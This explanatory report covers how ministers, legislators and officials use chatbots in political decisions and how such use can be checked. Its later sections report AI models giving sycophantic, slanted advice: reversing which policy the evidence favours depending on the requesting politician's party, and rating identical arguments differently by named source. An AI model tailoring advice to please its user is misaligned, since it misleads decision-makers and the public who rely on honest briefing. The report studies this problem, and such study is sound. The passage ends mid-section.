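# Protecting democracy from AI-assisted political decision-making: when and how such decisions should be checked

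## What is an AI-assisted political decision?

An AI-assisted political decision is a choice about policy, law or public spending in which an AI system's output informed the framing of the problem, the evidence, the options or the reasons. The system is usually a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and a person still casts the vote or signs the order. The people who make these decisions hold political office or work for someone who does, and they include ministers, legislators, their advisers, party staff and the officials who write briefs.

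In a hypothetical case, a housing minister has eight weeks to decide whether to cap rents in her country's five largest cities. She has one adviser who knows housing policy, 4,000 responses to a public consultation, and a ministry account with a chatbot.

Not every use of that account makes the decision AI-assisted. In *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, guidelines from the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, Helming and Marsh ask whether the chatbot's output could affect any of five things: the goal, whose interests count most, the story about causes and effects, the options and trade-offs, or the way the user justifies a recommendation. If it could affect even one, the decision counts as AI-assisted, and they advise users to treat doubtful cases the same way. An adviser can have the chatbot copy rent figures from forty reports into a spreadsheet without making the decision AI-assisted, although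 she should still verify the copying. If she also asks it which of those figures matter, the decision becomes AI-assisted because the answer could affect her recommendation.

*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) similarly distinguishes use that improves the language of a text from use that contributes to its substance. The two can overlap. For example, cutting a five-page brief to one page is a form of editing, but it also determines which caveats the minister will read.

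### Rulings on individuals and persuasion of voters

When an authority uses software to help decide whether a named person gets unemployment benefit, a visa or a flat in social housing, it applies existing rules to a single case. A rent cap, by contrast, is a new rule for everybody. The European Union's AI Act classes software that evaluates people's eligibility for essential benefits as "high-risk", which places extra duties on those who make and use it. The examples in the European Commission's *Essential Services* include a system that analyses whether someone qualifies for unemployment benefit and passes a recommendation to a case handler, and a chatbot that answers a case handler's legal questions about one person's application for care benefits. The Commission also lists help with examining asylum, visa and residence applications as a high-risk use.

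The same chatbot could help a minister decide whether the care benefit should exist at all, and that would be an AI-assisted political decision. The category depends on whether the decision concerns one person's case or the rule itself, not on which software is used.

The difference has practical consequences. When an authority refuses someone a benefit, that person gets a dated letter and can usually appeal. European data protection law also gives people specific protection against decisions "based solely on automated processing". *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), cites official guidelines under which an organisation cannot escape those rules by fabricating human involvement. If the minister leaves a city out of her rent cap, a tenant there receives no individual decision, and nobody would claim that a machine decided alone.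 It is harder to establish how much of the minister's reasoning came from the chatbot.

AI that campaigners aim at voters is a separate category. The AI Act also classes a system as high-risk if it is intended to influence an election, a referendum or how people vote, and if people are directly exposed to its output. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* lists examples including software that targets political advertisements, a campaign chatbot that simulates political dialogue with voters, and an application that matches voters to parties. Software that drafts slogans for party staff to review is not included. *Intentionality Unlocked*, an analysis by the European Partnership for Democracy, quotes the central condition from the Commission's draft guidelines, which is that a system must aim at electoral influence, "not merely be incidentally capable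 of it". The final guidelines are due by the end of 2026.

When politicians use AI to help make a decision, the output may influence the politicians themselves and voters may never see it, whereas in a campaign politicians use AI to influence the public. The same chat can include both uses. A party researcher who asks which rent policy belongs in the manifesto is working on a political decision, but she is campaigning when she then asks for a leaflet promoting that policy.

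### How a chatbot produces an answer

A chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI system that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Fourie and colleagues divide the training into three broad stages. In pre-training, the model learns the structure of language by predicting missing or following words across billions or trillions of examples. Developers then fine-tune it on smaller collections of text to improve it at particular tasks. In the last stage, alignment, they adjust it towards human preferences and safety requirements. A provider, or the ministry that runs the tool, can also add standing instructions.

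The model writes one token at a time, a token being a common word fragment or symbol. It converts the prompt (the text that the user enters) into numbers, computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one token from that distribution. The chosen token joins the text and the calculation starts again. In symbols, the probability of a whole answer with tokens t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on is

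P(answer | prompt) = P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × P(t₃ | prompt, t₁, t₂) × …

Suppose the text so far ends with "The main effect of a rent cap is". A model might give, to use made-up numbers, a 40 per cent probability to "lower" (as in lower rents), 30 per cent to "reduced" (as in reduced construction), and the rest to thousands of other tokens. It then picks the next token at random according to these probabilities. Picking "lower" starts a paragraph about tenants, while "reduced" starts one about builders. One word seldom determines a real answer so clearly, but this random selection is why the same question can get different answers at different times.

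The wording of a prompt matters because the prompt appears in every factor of the formula. "What do rent caps do to housing supply?" and "What do rent caps do for tenants?" lead to different probabilities from the first token on. Adding a sentence about who will read the answer can also change the probabilities. If the chatbot searches the web or reads an uploaded file, the text it retrieves is added to the prompt and has the same kind of effect.

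An LLM's output also depends on its training data. Fourie and colleagues point out that what is missing from the data is largely missing from the output, and that common formulations come out more readily than rare ones. They compare an LLM to a calculator, except that a calculator returns a correct number and an LLM returns a plausible continuation of a text. The comparison helps discourage people from treating the chatbot as a colleague. It fits less well when the adviser asks an open question, because someone using a calculator has already decided what to calculate.

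### Where AI can enter, and what the decision-maker can see

Political scientists disagree about whether policymaking moves through stages, and one well-known account describes it as "muddling through". Fourie and colleagues instead identify four functions: collecting information, interpreting it, synthesising it and drafting. Six points of entry are more useful for following a chatbot's output through the rent decision, though real ministries move back and forth between them.

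It begins with the definition of the problem. The adviser types that rents have risen 30 per cent in six years and asks what is going wrong. The answer describes a shortage of homes and slow planning permits. It might have described tenants with little bargaining power, wages that lag behind rents, or flats that investors keep empty. She can judge whether the framing on her screen is sensible, but she cannot see the framings she would have got by wording the question differently or asking it again. Because the definition reads naturally, it does not look like a choice, and she has little reason to look for others.

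Next she asks for the evidence, and gets a page of findings with eight references. She can open each reference, confirm that it exists, and compare the numbers. But as AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* stresses, the output also reflects choices about what to show, what to leave out and what to present as "consensus". Checking the eight references won't tell her whether a relevant one was left out.

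The chatbot saves the most time on the 4,000 consultation responses, which it sorts into themes with a percentage beside each. The adviser can open individual letters, but she would have to read a large share of them to find out which concerns were lost in a broader theme. For example, letters from twelve disabled tenants who fear that a cap will stop landlords from adapting flats may end up under "maintenance". The percentages also do not describe the public, since landlords' associations and tenants' unions write in far more than other people do. Consultations had this problem before AI, but precise percentages make it easier to forget. *How can LLMs Support Policy Researchers?* (2026) proposes a workflow for summarising public comment at scale. Its design goals include presenting results as the view of a specific community or body of text, and keeping clear points for human framing and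 oversight.

The chatbot then lists four options: a hard cap, a cap that rises with inflation, a cap with an exemption for new buildings, and a housing allowance in place of any cap. The adviser can compare the arguments for each, but nothing in the list shows whether an option is missing, such as a cap that expires after three years unless parliament renews it. The chatbot also ranks the options, but its answer may not state the criterion it used to judge which is best.

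More is visible at the drafting stage than at any other, since a lawyer can read every clause of a draft bill. Fourie and colleagues consider LLMs perhaps most capable as drafters. But a reader can still miss details that settle a policy question nobody put to the minister. If the draft exempts homes "first let after 1 January 2027", someone should have decided on that date. If it defines "dwelling" to exclude furnished rooms, the law will not cover a large part of the student market.

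Last, the adviser asks the chatbot for a statement explaining the decision to parliament. It gives three good reasons for a cap with an exemption for new buildings. The minister can tell whether she agrees with them, but members of parliament cannot tell whether those reasons led her to the decision or the chatbot wrote them after she had decided. After several rounds of editing, she may not be sure herself. Ministers have always had others write their justifications, but an official who wrote one can answer questions about it later.

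The minister sees less of this than the adviser does. She receives a two-page brief and may not know that a chatbot had any part in it unless someone tells her. By the time the lawyers are examining the bill, nobody is still reviewing the problem definition from the first week.

### Checking, oversight and contestability

These words mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. Checking is the act of examining a particular output, or a decision that rests on it, against some standard. For example, a colleague is checking when she opens the adviser's eight references.

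Oversight is the standing arrangement around such acts that sets out who has the duty, information and authority to monitor the use of AI and to step in. The European Data Protection Supervisor refers to at least one human operator being actively involved in monitoring. The European Commission's *Article 14*, the AI Act's text on human oversight, covers only high-risk systems, but its list of what overseers must be able to do is useful more widely. They must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. A ministry rule that names the colleague, gives her two days and lets her send the brief back is a form of oversight.

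Contestability is the practical ability of affected people, political opponents, courts or oversight bodies to challenge a decision and have it changed. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) lists contestation, rules, documentation and review as procedures that make delegated action "legible and challengeable" in a democracy. If a tenants' union can find out how the ministry arrived at the exemption for new buildings, argue that it ignored contrary evidence, and force it to reconsider, the decision is contestable. A ministry can check its briefs carefully in private and still give outsiders nothing they could use to challenge the decision, and a court may hear a challenge to a decision that nobody checked.

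Two more terms recur in nearly every policy on the subject. A decision process has a human in the loop if a person must review or approve an AI output before it takes effect. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, or to miss what that output leaves out.

Checks also differ in what starts them. A routine check is a normal step of the work, or is done on a regular sample of it, while a triggered check starts only after a complaint, a leak, an error or a legal challenge. The usual metaphors for these come from *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984), which describes how the United States Congress supervises government agencies. Congress can send out "police patrols" to inspect agencies on its own initiative, or it can rely on "fire alarms", procedures through which affected groups report problems. Fire alarms take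 less work for Congress because the people with the most at stake do the watching.

In the rent case, a monthly review of six randomly chosen briefs would be a patrol, and an inquiry after a newspaper prints the adviser's chat log would be the response to an alarm. The alarm works only if somebody notices the problem, and the disabled tenants whose letters ended up under "maintenance" have no way of knowing this.

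## How are politicians and governments using AI in their decisions?

Governments publish much more about the AI tools they run than about what people ask those tools, so the evidence for known cases varies widely in strength. Some cases are confirmed by an official record or by the institution that runs the tool. Others are self-reported, with only a politician's word as evidence. A few are only alleged, meaning outsiders have inferred the use of AI from the result. Even for confirmed cases, the evidence usually shows that a tool exists and what it is for, but seldom what it contributed to a particular decision.

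### Second opinions

In August 2025 Ulf Kristersson, the prime minister of Sweden, told the business newspaper *Dagens Industri* that he often used AI for a second opinion. *AI in government?* (Thanh Danh, 2025) quotes the questions he had in mind: "What have others done? And should we think the complete opposite?" According to Euronews, he named ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat. His questions seek options as well as evidence, so the answers could affect the substance of a decision. This is his own account, and none of his quoted remarks connects the habit to a particular policy.

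His critics had different worries. Simone Fischer-Hübner, a computer scientist at Karlstad University, worried that sensitive data could leak. An editorial in the newspaper *Aftonbladet* accused him of joining a technology craze promoted by economic elites. Virginia Dignum, professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, objected to the advice itself, saying, "We didn't vote for ChatGPT." She argued that a chatbot has no political opinion and only reworks the views in its training data, and that relying on it for simple things leads to overconfidence.

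Kristersson's spokesman, Tom Samuelsson, replied that no security-sensitive information went into the chatbots and that the prime minister used them "more as a ballpark", according to Mothership's *Swedish prime minister roasted for using ChatGPT 'quite often' for 2nd opinion* (2025). This is a reasonable answer to Fischer-Hübner but a much weaker one to Dignum, because a rough first estimate can influence all the thinking that follows.

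Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, also says he uses AI regularly, and Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, says he uses a chatbot to structure his thoughts. AlgorithmWatch cites a study by the Lithuanian public broadcaster LRT as evidence that ministers use chatbots this way.

The British government said in reply to a freedom of information request that neither the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, nor the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had used a chatbot for ministerial business since taking office in September 2025. Tech.eu reports that Narayan does use ChatGPT for background research in a personal capacity, and that Kendall's predecessor, Peter Kyle, had asked it for policy advice. A government spokesperson said that AI tools "support the work that they direct", so a chatbot may still have helped write the ministers' briefs.

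### Research and briefing papers

The best-documented tool for such briefs is Redbox, a chatbot that the British government built for its officials. Its developers wanted it to search government papers and condense them into briefings. The ultimate aim was to give every civil servant in the country access to it, according to the BBC's *AI chatbot for civil servants moves a step closer*.

In April 2025 DSIT, the British department for science and technology, published an official record of Redbox, an AI tool. About 2,000 people in DSIT, the Cabinet Office and the prime minister's office were using it that February. They could upload documents, choose between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and ask for summaries, groupings of themes or redrafts. Redbox did not search the internet. DSIT stated that there was "no decision making process integration", yet it also listed help with "decision-making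 and policy development" among the benefits. These statements can both be true, because no procedure required officials to consult Redbox before a decision, but they could still paste its summaries into a minister's brief. DSIT left users to check the answers, and a reminder under each one said that the models make mistakes.

By the summer of 2025 Redbox had over 6,000 users, who sent 30,000 messages a week, according to AlgorithmWatch. That is about five messages per user a week, which suggests that most people used it only occasionally. In October the government's Incubator for AI, which had built Redbox, announced on its *Insights* page that it was shutting the tool down. A minister later explained in a letter that several of the government's AI pilots had been "superseded by more modern, widely available platforms", according to Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic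 changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026). In the same round of closures, the government ended Parlex, a tool for searching and analysing decades of parliamentary debate.

UK government departments have moved to commercial AI products. The Cabinet Office switched to Google's Gemini, according to AlgorithmWatch, and Microsoft's Copilot Chat became free to many departments. The Ministry of Justice agreed to give 2,500 employees ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's version for organisations, according to OpenAI's *The next chapter for UK sovereign AI*. The largest rollout is at the tax authority, HMRC, which began with 32,000 Copilot licences in 2025 and planned 50,000 for 2026, according to *HMRC Launches Largest Government Copilot Rollout* (Horton, 2025).

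A licence shows only that someone may use the tool, and many people at a tax authority have little to do with policy. Trials give some evidence of actual use. ITPro's *Civil servants started using Microsoft Copilot to speed up admin tasks* reports that over 20,000 civil servants saved an average of 26 minutes a day in a three-month Copilot trial, and mentions summarising emails, updating records and preparing reports as uses. In a trial with 1,000 licences, only about 30 per cent of users opened Copilot daily, and users averaged 1.14 actions a day. These figures are second-hand, from PC Perspective's *The M365 Copilot Assitants, Zey Do Nothing* (2025), so they need some caution. But they are consistent with the government's finding, in the Civil Service's *One Big Thing 'AI for All' is live* (2025), that only 28 per cent of civil servants felt confident using AI at work.

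Britain's trade department adapted Redbox's code for its own staff and now runs the result as DBT Assist, which *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026) describes as a set of tools for specific tasks. One of them, the Submissions Checker, reviews the papers that officials send to ministers for a decision. Another, still in development, is a planner that draws on precedents from trade negotiations. A policy adviser told the team that the checker "challenges the clarity of argument and evidence bases". The checker's existence is confirmed, but the evidence for its usefulness is this one user's comment, quoted by its makers. If officials revise a submission until the checker finds no more problems, the tool has some influence over what counts as a good argument, even though it didn't write the paper.

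Switzerland's GovGPT is less well documented. AlgorithmWatch found repeated mentions of it in the Swiss media but none on official government websites. It runs on Llama, a Meta model that others can download and run themselves. Two German states have their own assistants, F13 in Baden-Württemberg and LLMoin in Hamburg. These choices partly reflect a concern about dependence on American companies. The same concern appears in Germany's federal guidelines on AI, but it evidently mattered less to the British government.

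Legislators also use chatbots for research. In CityNews' *MPs split on whether AI should be used in House of Commons* (2026), Canadian Conservative MP Luc Berthold says he uses AI for research and will keep a sentence if it is really good. His colleague Scott Reid consulted it during question period to find out which House rule a heckler was breaking. Both cases are self-reported, and Reid's was a simple lookup that he could check in the rulebook.

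### Amendments, bills and regulations

Friedrich Merz, the German chancellor, has described trying an AI tool on a bill for the "active pension", a scheme for people who work past retirement age. He found it "astonishing what the AI offered, even down to specific wording". AlgorithmWatch, which quotes the speech, notes that he did not say what type of tool he used. This is Merz's own account, and it does not show whether the tool influenced the law. He did not claim that any of its wording ended up in the law, and since the government had already decided to pursue the project, he may have just been testing what the tool could do.

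Parliaments have adopted AI more formally, and *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes several cases. The Italian Senate says it uses AI to handle large numbers of amendments. The software groups similar proposals, identifies overlaps and flags possible filibustering, and staff then compare the substance. Italy's Chamber of Deputies has backed GENAI4LEX-B, a project that summarises committee amendments and checks bills against drafting standards.

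Checking whether a bill numbers its clauses correctly is close to clerical work. Flagging amendments as a filibuster is more political, because an opposition party may regard forty similar amendments as forty separate objections. Grouping amendments can hide small differences between them, as with the tenants' letters filed under "maintenance".

Brazil's Chamber of Deputies uses a program called Ulysses to analyse and classify legislative material. The Chamber is adding an internal chatbot, Ulysses Chat, and making it easier for staff to use Claude, Gemini and GPT. This considerably widens the range of uses, since staff can ask a general chatbot anything, including what a bill should say.

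In a narrower trial in 2025, New Zealand's Parliamentary Counsel Office, which drafts the country's laws, tested AI on first drafts of explanatory notes, which tell readers what each clause of a bill does. The office treated the trial as a proof of concept and explicitly linked it to concerns about over-reliance and control of data. Explanatory notes don't change the law, but busy legislators may read them instead of the bill's clauses.

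In the United States, the use of AI extends to regulations, the detailed rules that agencies write under powers from Congress. Stokel-Walker cites a report by the news organisation ProPublica in which Daniel Cohen, a lawyer at the Department of Transportation, described plans to speed up deregulation with Gemini, including by drafting the supporting text for new rules. Cohen was describing a plan, and his account does not identify a finished rule with AI-written reasons. The supporting text matters because it explains why the agency chose the rule, and a court can strike the rule down if the agency has not followed the required procedures. Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, was shocked by how casually officials discussed handing over this work.

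### Speeches, questions and motions

The most precise figures on politicians' use of AI come from analyses of their on-the-record statements. The Economist's *AI-written speeches are taking over politics* used Pangram, a program trained to distinguish AI-written from human text, to analyse parliamentary debates. LBC's *Are politicians allowed to use AI?* covers a study in which researchers at Edinburgh Napier University and Chalmers University of Technology instead searched for phrases and word combinations typical of LLMs. Qazinform's *AI in parliament?* reports that Dutch journalists used Pangram on speeches by all 150 members of their lower house.

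| Legislature | What they counted | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Words spoken in debates | 1 in 10 drafted by AI | The Economist |
| United Kingdom | Speeches with AI-assisted content | 243 of 4,200 | LBC |
| Canada | Contributions of over 100 words, late 2025 | Up to 20 per cent flagged | CityNews |
| Netherlands | Members who gave an opening speech with at least half AI text | 68 of 150 | Qazinform |
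| Netherlands | Written questions to the government | About a quarter AI-assisted | Qazinform |
| Sweden | Motions in the 2025–26 session | Nearly 10 per cent AI-assisted | LBC |
| Norway | Proposed laws | One-third contained AI text | The Economist |

The two British figures are hard to reconcile. The share of speeches with any AI content should normally be higher than the share of words drafted by AI, but here it is lower, at just under 6 per cent. Different methods and periods probably explain the gap. False positives seem a less likely explanation for the higher figure, because Pangram's makers claim a rate of one in 24,000 and the program flags hardly any speeches from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

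Detection is more reliable than asking politicians whether they use AI. When *The Economist* approached the heaviest users in the British Parliament, the most common response was surprise and denial. MPs have a motive to deny it, since polling for the magazine found that voters strongly disapprove of politicians using AI to write. The Labour MP Steve Yemm, though, freely credits the software. In the Netherlands, all the members whom the journalists identified acknowledged using AI, but said they used it mainly to improve sentences, shorten texts or refine arguments. Refining arguments goes beyond editing, because an argument is the reason a politician gives for a position.

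None of this shows who chose the position. An MP can decide to oppose a rent cap and then have a chatbot write the speech. Motions and bills are closer to decisions than speeches are, but "contained AI text" could mean a sentence of background or a clause that creates a new duty. The figures are also least informative about the people with the most power. Pangram rarely flags speeches by British ministers and party leaders, who have better-resourced speechwriting teams. If a minister uses a chatbot to choose between options and a human speechwriter then explains her choice, a detector won't pick up the chatbot's role.

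### The tariff formula and the "AI minister"

Two famous cases are weaker evidence than their fame suggests. In April 2025 the Trump administration announced tariffs with strange-looking rates, including high ones for very poor countries that buy few American products. Observers soon worked out the formula. For a country from which the United States imports goods worth m and to which it exports goods worth x, the rate was roughly

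tariff = ½ × (m − x) / m, with a minimum of 10 per cent.

If a country sells the United States $100 of goods and buys $40 in return, the US deficit is 60 per cent of its imports from that country, and the tariff would be half of that, or 30 per cent. Several chatbots gave this type of formula when people asked them how to "solve" trade deficits, but warned that it was simplistic and risky.

The claim that an official took the formula from a chatbot is an unproven allegation based only on the resemblance. Dividing the deficit by imports is about the simplest way to turn a trade imbalance into a percentage, so a person could easily have come up with it unaided. LLMs favour common and simple formulations, so the match would be unsurprising even if nobody in the administration had asked one. People who already know the formula can also word a prompt so that an LLM is more likely to produce it.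 AlgorithmWatch uses the case as an extreme example of possible influence and calls it "admittedly unprovable", but a chat log or a dated working paper could still settle the matter.

Albania has appointed an "AI minister", Diella, but its powers are unclear. Diella began as an assistant on the government's online portal, where it helps citizens obtain documents. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a minister and promised that it would gradually take over decisions on public tenders to reduce corruption. The decree on the new government made Rama responsible for setting it up and running it. The announcement is not evidence that Diella has chosen a winning bidder, let alone that it votes in cabinet or sets policy.

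Even if Diella did rank bids, it would be judging individual companies by criteria that people had set. That is closer to ruling on a benefit claim than to deciding which roads Albania should build. People also remain involved in the process when software is used. By January 2026, the state agency that created Diella was under investigation over alleged contract manipulation.

### How often AI changes a decision

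Nobody knows how often AI output has changed a political decision. Researchers would need to know what a minister would have chosen without it, which they can't learn from licences, messages or flagged speeches. They would need a note of her view from before she or her adviser consulted a chatbot, or a second brief that another official had prepared without using a chatbot.

Existing records are poorly suited to showing how politicians use AI in their decisions. Redbox stored what users entered for 30 days, and according to DSIT even administrators could not read it. Lists of politicians' real prompts are rare, and politicians' memories are a poor substitute.

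The amount of use is also a poor guide to how much AI influences decisions. Most of the 30,000 weekly messages to Redbox could have been requests to shorten a text and had no effect on policy. In the rent case, a single question to an AI in the first week might keep a housing allowance off the list of options the minister sees.

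## How can AI advice be slanted when its facts are correct?

A brief can mislead a minister even when every figure in it is right. Suppose it is true both that rent caps lower rents for sitting tenants and that they lead developers to build fewer flats. Anyone summarising what the evidence supports has to decide how much weight to give each finding, and checking the figures won't show whether those weights are reasonable. Advice is slanted, as the term is used here, when something other than the evidence influences which findings are included, how they are weighted, or what is concluded from them.

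Researchers look for slant by changing only one detail of a prompt and comparing the answers. Because a chatbot can answer the same question differently by chance, the better studies run each version of the prompt many times.

### The reader's party

AlgorithmWatch tried this with a briefing on AI regulation. The prompt described a policy analyst preparing material for a committee hearing in the Bundestag, the German parliament. Two politicians' offices had emailed her for help with their testimony, and the model had to draft a reply to each. Each reply had to say which position the evidence supported better overall, A (for strong regulation) or B (against it), and with how much confidence.

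The first email came from the office of Saskia Esken of the centre-left SPD, and the model replied that the evidence favoured A. The second came from the office of Friedrich Merz of the centre-right CDU, and the model replied that the evidence favoured B. It gave both answers with medium confidence. Both emails included a request for an evidence-based answer that acknowledged uncertainties, which a careful official might add as a safeguard, but the request did not prevent the reversal.

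The emails differed in more than the party name. Esken's office wrote that it supported strong regulation and feared that large firms would entrench their power, while Merz's office worried about compliance costs and barriers to entry. The prompt also told the model to be as helpful as possible to each recipient. Any of these could have changed the verdict. The test was also small, and AlgorithmWatch reports other cases in which similar changes had no such effect, or in which the chatbot pointed out that the request presupposed a conclusion. So the test shows that a reversal can happen, but not how often.

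Sycophancy is a model's tendency to adjust its answer to what the user seems to want or believe. It matters little to a ministry whether the minister's name or the stated worry triggers this, because a real request from a minister's office is likely to contain both. Some of the official guidance and training that AlgorithmWatch reviewed even advises people to add context such as "this is for Minister X".

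Larger studies suggest that the effect is common. Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026), in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, cite work by Bisbee and colleagues in which models adjusted their agreement and confidence to the user's inferred ideology in most conversations. They also ran nearly 150,000 conversations of their own, in which one LLM played a user and argued with another, mostly over the 62 propositions of a political questionnaire. Left-wing and right-wing users each argued on both sides, which separated a user's politics from the position she defended. For example, a left-wing user might oppose a tax increase because it burdens workers, and a right-wing user because it extends the power of the state.

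The models accepted arguments from left-leaning users more often, even when both kinds of user defended the same position. Sycophancy alone would not produce this, because it would favour whichever user was talking. But the two kinds of user also gave different arguments, so the models may have responded to the arguments rather than to the user. The four models were also open-weight ones, which anybody can download, rather than the commercial chatbots that ministers say they use, and the largest had 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

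### The source's name

An adviser also pastes other people's arguments into an AI system and asks how strong they are. If the system's rating changes when only the named source changes, that is a source attribution effect. This resembles sycophancy, but *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) attributes the same wrong answer either to an expert source or to a user who claims expertise, and concludes that the two effects are not interchangeable.

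The largest measurement comes from Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*. Four models gave 192,000 ratings of their agreement with 4,800 statements on 24 social and political topics. Each statement was presented under ten conditions, such as with no named source, or attributed to "a person from China" or another LLM. According to Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, the models agreed less with statements attributed to a person from China. DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model, showed the sharpest drop. One statement in favour of Taiwan's independence received 85 per cent agreement without a source and 0 per cent under the Chinese label, with the explanation that a Chinese individual "is expected to align with the Chinese government's position".

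This looks more like a judgement that the opinion doesn't fit the speaker than like dislike of Chinese people. Michele Loi, a philosopher at the University of Milan who also co-wrote the AlgorithmWatch analysis, investigated that possibility in an exploratory audit of 26 runs. In most runs, an auditing model showed the target model a short policy argument, asked it to rate the argument's strength from 0 to 1, and then presented the same text under six different names. The target was Claude Sonnet 4 in fifteen runs and GPT-4o in eleven.

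In one run, the text defended Germany's debt brake, the constitutional limit on government borrowing. It scored 0.65 both without a source and when attributed to Christian Lindner, a politician from the pro-market FDP. It scored 0.60 when attributed to Esken, and the model's stated reason was that the position seemed inconsistent with her party's usual stance on public investment. AlgorithmWatch reports a Swiss example in which an argument for nuclear power scored 0.78 when attributed to a university's economic institute and 0.58 when attributed to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which campaigns against nuclear power.

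The audit could only produce a hypothesis, as Loi acknowledges. In most runs, the model gave its ratings in a single conversation, so it had access to its earlier scores and might have treated the repeated question as a cue to give a different one. Two sets of results suggest that this matters. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated an argument against comprehensive AI regulation in one continuous conversation, its scores varied by 0.25 in one run and 0.30 in another. They varied by 0.03 in a run where the auditor deleted the earlier answers before each new request. In eight other runs, the scores did not change at all.

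Loi therefore tested the hypothesis in a second study, *The Argument and the Letterhead*, after publicly registering the design. It used six fixed texts that argued opposite sides on American AI policy, the German debt brake and Swiss nuclear energy. Each rating came from a separate request that carried over nothing from the others. He collected 2,976 usable ratings from five chat systems and an evaluation tool called Jev.

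The design rests on a piece of arithmetic. Suppose a model simply likes some sources more than others, so that its score for a text t under a source s is

score(s, t) = quality(t) + liking(s).

The gap between two sources A and B on the same text is then

score(A, t) − score(B, t) = liking(A) − liking(B).

The quality of the text cancels out, so a fixed liking produces the same gap on every text. If the gap changes from one text to another, something else must be affecting it. Statisticians call the difference between the gaps on two texts an interaction.

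In the clearest case, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Sol rated two arguments about AI policy. The sources were CODEPINK, an American anti-war organisation, and the College Republicans, a student group.

| Argument | CODEPINK | College Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | 0.359 | 0.639 | −0.280 |
| Civil rights | 0.742 | 0.721 | +0.021 |

The interaction is −0.280 − 0.021 = −0.301. If the model had marked CODEPINK down by 0.280 whatever the text, the civil-rights argument would have scored 0.441 under that name, but it scored 0.742. A difference in quality between the texts can't explain the result either, because a better text raises the score under both names. But the arithmetic rules out only a preference that shifts every score by the same amount. A dislike of CODEPINK that faded as texts got stronger could also narrow the gap, though it would have to vanish by a score of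 about 0.7.

Loi favors the explanation that the models give an argument a lower score when it does not fit its supposed author. The model's written assessment of the national-security text did include doubts that CODEPINK would have made that argument. But Loi read the written assessments for only five pairs, which he chose after collecting the data, and a model's stated reason may not be what produced its score. The sources also differed in how well known they are and how much they know about the subject, which could have affected the scores. Poor fit cannot explain everything, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 treated the far-right AfD and the Junge Liberale, the youth wing of the FDP, differently although both were on the same side of the debt-brake debate.

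The size of the effect also depended on the system. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Sol each showed interactions larger than 0.05, Loi's benchmark for a notable effect, on at least one German and one Swiss comparison. GPT-4o and Jev stayed below 0.05 on every pair he tested. The source may still affect their ratings, because the interaction is also small when changing the source shifts the ratings of both texts by the same amount. Loi did not collect ratings without a source, so his results cannot show whether CODEPINK's name lowered the national-security score or the College Republicans' name raised it.

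Other experiments confirm that a name or label can matter, though its effect may vary. In *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026), simulated readers rated identical social media posts with and without the names of Spanish party leaders. Naming any of the three leaders lowered agreement on every topic. Naming Santiago Abascal, leader of the far-right party Vox, lowered support from 50 to 40 per cent. One model simulated all the readers by playing assigned characters rather than assessing policy.

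*Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) found models' judgments to be much more stable. The researchers showed 505 people and three commercial models news comments labelled as written by a human or an AI, or with no label. People rated the logical accuracy of comments with faulty logic at 3.35 out of 5 when the label said "human" and 2.40 when there was no label, while the models' ratings hardly changed. However, the researchers deliberately chose neutral topics, and "written by a human" implies no political position that an argument could contradict. Authorship labels can also sway models on other tasks. In *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025), models rated creative writing lower when it carried an AI label.

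### Should a model ignore the source?

Hiding the names would remove the effect, but Loi objects that it would also remove evidence. Who presents a claim makes no difference when the reader can check it directly, as with a proof or a calculation. But much of what reaches a ministry is testimony, which the reader has to take partly on trust. If a landlords' association reports that its members would keep building under a rent cap that exempts new homes, the report is more credible because the association had good reasons to say the opposite.

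This inference holds only if the association really made the statement and was hurt by making it, for example because it angered its members. A concession can also be a tactic to make the rest of a submission more persuasive. Loi objects that the models have no visible rule for telling these cases apart. In one audit run, the model raised its score for an argument for reforming the debt brake from 0.65 to 0.75 when the argument was attributed to Lindner, because a fiscal conservative's change of mind suggested that the problem was serious. In the other debt-brake run, the model counted it against Esken that the argument was unexpected from her. The model also wrote at the end of one conversation that an argument's strength should not depend on who makes it, and at the end of another that considering the source is important.

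He proposes judging three things separately: how good the reasoning is, how credible the source is on this subject, and whether the source really said it. This seems right for the rent case. If the tenants' union opposes a hard cap and the chatbot rates its argument as weak, the adviser needs to know whether the logic is poor or the rating is low because a tenants' union seemed unlikely to have made that argument. She has the signed letter on her desk, so the second reason is irrelevant. If the three judgements are combined, the summary may play down the groups that broke with their usual position, and these are often the groups a minister seeking a compromise most needs to hear from.

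### Plausible reasons for unfamiliar laws

A model can also justify a decision with reasons that nobody had when making it. This is harder to spot than a false statistic, because a reason such as "the measure will reduce the burden on local authorities" may be sensible even if it played no part in the decision.

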